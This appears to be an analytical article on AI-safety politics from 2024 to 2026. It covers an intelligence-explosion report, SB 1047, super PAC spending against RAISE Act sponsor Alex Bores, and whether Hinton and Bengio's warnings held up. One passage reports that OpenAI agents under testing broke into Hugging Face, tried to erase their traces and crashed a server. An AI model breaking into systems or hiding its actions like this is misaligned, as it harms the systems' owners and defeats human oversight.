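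If nothing slowed this down, AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, according to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). A year's work would then take about five weeks. But training a large model takes three months or more, so much of the gain would have to come from better software that didn't need a full training run each time. The underlying report lists this obstacle along with shortages of data and computing power, diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. Olson's *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself* (2026) says the report considers an explosion far from certain. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos* (2026) adds that the report describes its evidence as preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect.

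Chan and colleagues want governments to do three things:

1. See how much AI research is automated, for example by placing independent auditors inside the companies.
2. Develop ways to slow an explosion down, such as safety requirements for continued development, a speed limit on capabilities, and the option to shut down risky experiments.
3. Prepare emergency plans for the consequences, including mass job losses and loss of control over AI systems.

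They also warned that a government could abuse badly designed rules to slow down every company except its favourite.

The authors give examples of measures but don't back a particular bill. Hendrycks deliberately left remedies out of the 2023 extinction statement, but by 2026 scientists from four leading companies were willing to put their names to a list of them.

#### Had OpenAI forgiven Hinton?

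Seventeen months after Hinton asked two attorneys general to stop OpenAI's restructuring, he and Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, were co-authors. Some climate scientists interviewed by Messling and colleagues feared that advocacy would lose them their colleagues' respect, but Pachocki, at least, evidently still respected Hinton enough to write with him.

That is weak evidence about the rest of the profession, because co-authors choose each other and the author list doesn't show who declined. LeCun did not take part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. Pachocki could co-author the paper without agreeing with Hinton about the restructuring, because the paper's three priorities don't include who should control an AI company.

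Pachocki's signature doesn't commit OpenAI to anything, and neither did Altman's in 2023. A sceptic could add that AI companies may attract investors by saying their systems might soon replace millions of researchers. Much of the paper's evidence comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports about themselves, and Diario TI notes that Anthropic's observations don't independently confirm the paper's hypotheses.

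### The campaign against Alex Bores

In 2024 opponents of SB 1047 mostly attacked the bill, its sponsors and the groups behind it rather than the signers. LeCun came closest to dismissing Hinton by name when he replied that the bill's supporters had a "distorted view". The most expensive attacks came later and targeted Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, during his run for Congress.

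Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it works separately from the candidates. In December 2025, Axios reported, it began running advertisements claiming that the RAISE Act would "fail to keep people safe" and "crush jobs", which makes the act sound both too weak and too strict. Others attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company. Hinton's and Bengio's knowledge of neural networks would not help a voter judge these attacks.

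Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that groups wanting AI regulation spent more than twice as much to help him.

| Spender | Side | Amount | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Over $8 million | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, Perplexity and others |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | Over $13 million | Part of a network that Anthropic funds indirectly |
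| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive |
| DREAM NYC | For Bores | $2.5 million | AI workers and people with links to effective altruism |
| Michael Bloomberg | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million | A former mayor of New York |

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by 35 per cent to 39. It is hard to blame his loss on the advertisements against him. Lasher had the support of Governor Hochul and of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman whose seat it was. Bores' odds on the betting market Kalshi rose from 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 per cent on the day before the vote. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community* (2026) credits spending by AI-linked groups with raising Bores' profile, so he might have done worse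 without the attacks.

The campaign may still work as a deterrent. Transformer compared it to the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which spent more than $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown, who lost. Hinton, who is retired in Toronto, can endorse a bill without electoral risk, but the legislator who introduces it has to face voters. A legislator elsewhere who is thinking of sponsoring an AI bill will notice that Bores spent months answering attacks and didn't win, but also that over $19 million went toward helping him.

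The money also makes it harder to describe the argument as one between disinterested scientists and a self-interested industry. Anthropic would have to obey laws like the RAISE Act, but it indirectly funded the largest group helping Bores, so opponents can fairly ask what the company expects to gain. OpenAI's president helped pay for the campaign against a bill's sponsor, and three months later OpenAI's chief scientist published a paper with two of the bill's best-known supporters.

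Donald Trump's objections were about policy more than any scientist's reputation. In a speech to the UN General Assembly, he rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI and said the United States would not stifle the technology's growth, according to Key4biz's *Più governance pubblica contro i rischi dell'AI, la ricerca*. He has argued that existing law is enough and that America must stay ahead of China. Even so, his government agreed with China that September to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, RMF24's *Na taką samodzielność AI pozwolić nie możemy. Eksperci ostrzegają* reported.

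### Did the professors' forecast come true?

In August 2024 Bengio and colleagues made two predictions that readers can now check. They said the mistake of stripping down SB 1047 would become "even more evident within a year", and they saw "a real possibility" that, without precautions, some catastrophic risks "could emerge within years, rather than decades".

#### By August 2025

More capable systems did appear. The Assembly staff noted in July 2025 that OpenAI's o3 beat human experts on some tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Developers also began to treat their own models as more dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons. In July OpenAI classified its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology and chemistry.

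Both companies made their classifications as a precaution, and neither claimed to have proved that its model could give that kind of help. A critic of SB 1047 could also point out that the companies took these precautions without the law, as opponents had said responsible developers would. The professors' best reply is that a company can drop a voluntary precaution when it becomes expensive.

Some of the evidence officials cited for the danger was older than the letter. The staff's main example of AI and chemical weapons dated from 2022 and concerned a drug-design program, so it couldn't show that the danger had become more evident since August 2024. However, California's expert group reported in June 2025 that the evidence on weapons had grown since the veto.

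No catastrophe occurred in that year, and the professors hadn't predicted one. Readers' views on whether the veto looked more like a mistake depended on how much they valued precaution. Someone who thought in 2024 that California should wait for proof of harm could still think so in August 2025.

#### By late 2026

The second prediction has proved more accurate, particularly the professors' warning that "autonomous AI agents" able to act without human direction would make the other dangers worse. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to erase their traces. RMF24 also lists intrusions into websites of the Australian health system and American government agencies. Olson reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, mostly without any known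 harm outside the companies.

In 2024 some investors called such fears science fiction. After the September briefing, Ted Lieu described recent events as a science-fiction scenario that had literally happened, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*.

The professors were therefore right about the kind of behaviour to expect, but it is still unclear how bad it will get. Nobody has reported that these incidents came close to what SB 1047 counted as a critical harm. A critic can answer Hinton's comparison with Chernobyl, where people died, by calling them expensive security failures of the kind software companies have always had.

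The evidence on weapons is weaker. In 2026 researchers reported a randomised trial in which novices who could use AI models did not perform significantly better at laboratory biology tasks than novices who had only the internet. This counts against the fear that chatbots would soon enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and its result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Because the participants were novices, it also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

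Supporters must also show that SB 1047 would have made a difference. The bill banned the release of unreasonably risky models, but OpenAI's agents did the damage during testing. It would have required OpenAI to be able to shut its models down, but that helps only if someone does so, and OpenAI had resumed the evaluations in July after the agents crashed a server. An outside auditor might have objected to resuming them. Under the bill's 72-hour rule for reporting safety incidents, the state might have learned of the crash before the agents reached Hugging Face, if OpenAI had recognised it as a safety incident.

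California already had SB 53 by then, and it didn't prevent the attack. The facts allow opponents of regulation to call that a failure of state law, but they also allow Hinton's side to answer that the legislature had removed compulsory audits from SB 53.

Given how the second prediction was worded, it was also true that almost no outcome could have proved the professors wrong. If nothing bad had happened, they could have credited the precautions or said that a real possibility had not come about. They therefore deserve only modest credit for being right. Hinton's warning that Congress has "Maybe a year" has the same weakness, since he didn't say what people would observe in September 2027 if he was right. Opponents will probably quote it back to him if that month is uneventful.

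### What else could explain their standing?

Hinton won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, nine days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Reporters have since routinely introduced him as a Nobel laureate, which makes him a more attractive speaker whatever he has signed. An increase in invitations after 2024 therefore can't show that endorsing the bill helped him. The campaign may even have damaged his reputation, with the prize more than making up for the loss.

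Bengio is a useful comparison because he backed much the same bills and has no Nobel. In September 2026, RMF24 described him as the head of the United Nations' panel of AI experts, which the General Assembly created in 2025. He took that role after publicly supporting SB 1047, so his endorsements evidently didn't disqualify him at an institution that has to satisfy many governments. But he already led the International AI Safety Report, which is a more obvious reason to choose him than any letter.

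AI's progress may explain more of lawmakers' attention than either man's prizes do. Exame notes that the best systems in 2023 could do only tasks that took an expert seconds, and that by 2026 they could do some that took hours or days. The share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. A senator who ignored Hinton in 2023 had better reasons to listen three years later, even if her opinion of him hadn't changed. The bills by Lieu, Moran and Kennedy support this, because all three lawmakers could point to a recent attack.

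Hinton has joined with political figures on both the right and the left. His October 2025 petition united him with Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the conservative activist Steve Bannon, according to The National (2025). The next month he appeared on stage with Sanders and said that many billionaires hadn't understood that unpaid workers can't buy their products. That claim is about economics, which is outside his field, and it sounds more like Sanders than like a computer scientist. Ten months later he was in the Capitol as Sanders' guest.

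In the experiments on scientists' advocacy, association with a party did more damage than support for a policy. If Republicans come to see Hinton as Sanders' expert, they could stop listening to him, which they would not have done over a letter about testing standards. The attendance at the briefing can't show whether this has already happened. Republicans may have stayed away because of Hinton or Sanders, because Trump had rejected new rules, or because the House was leaving for its recess before the November elections.
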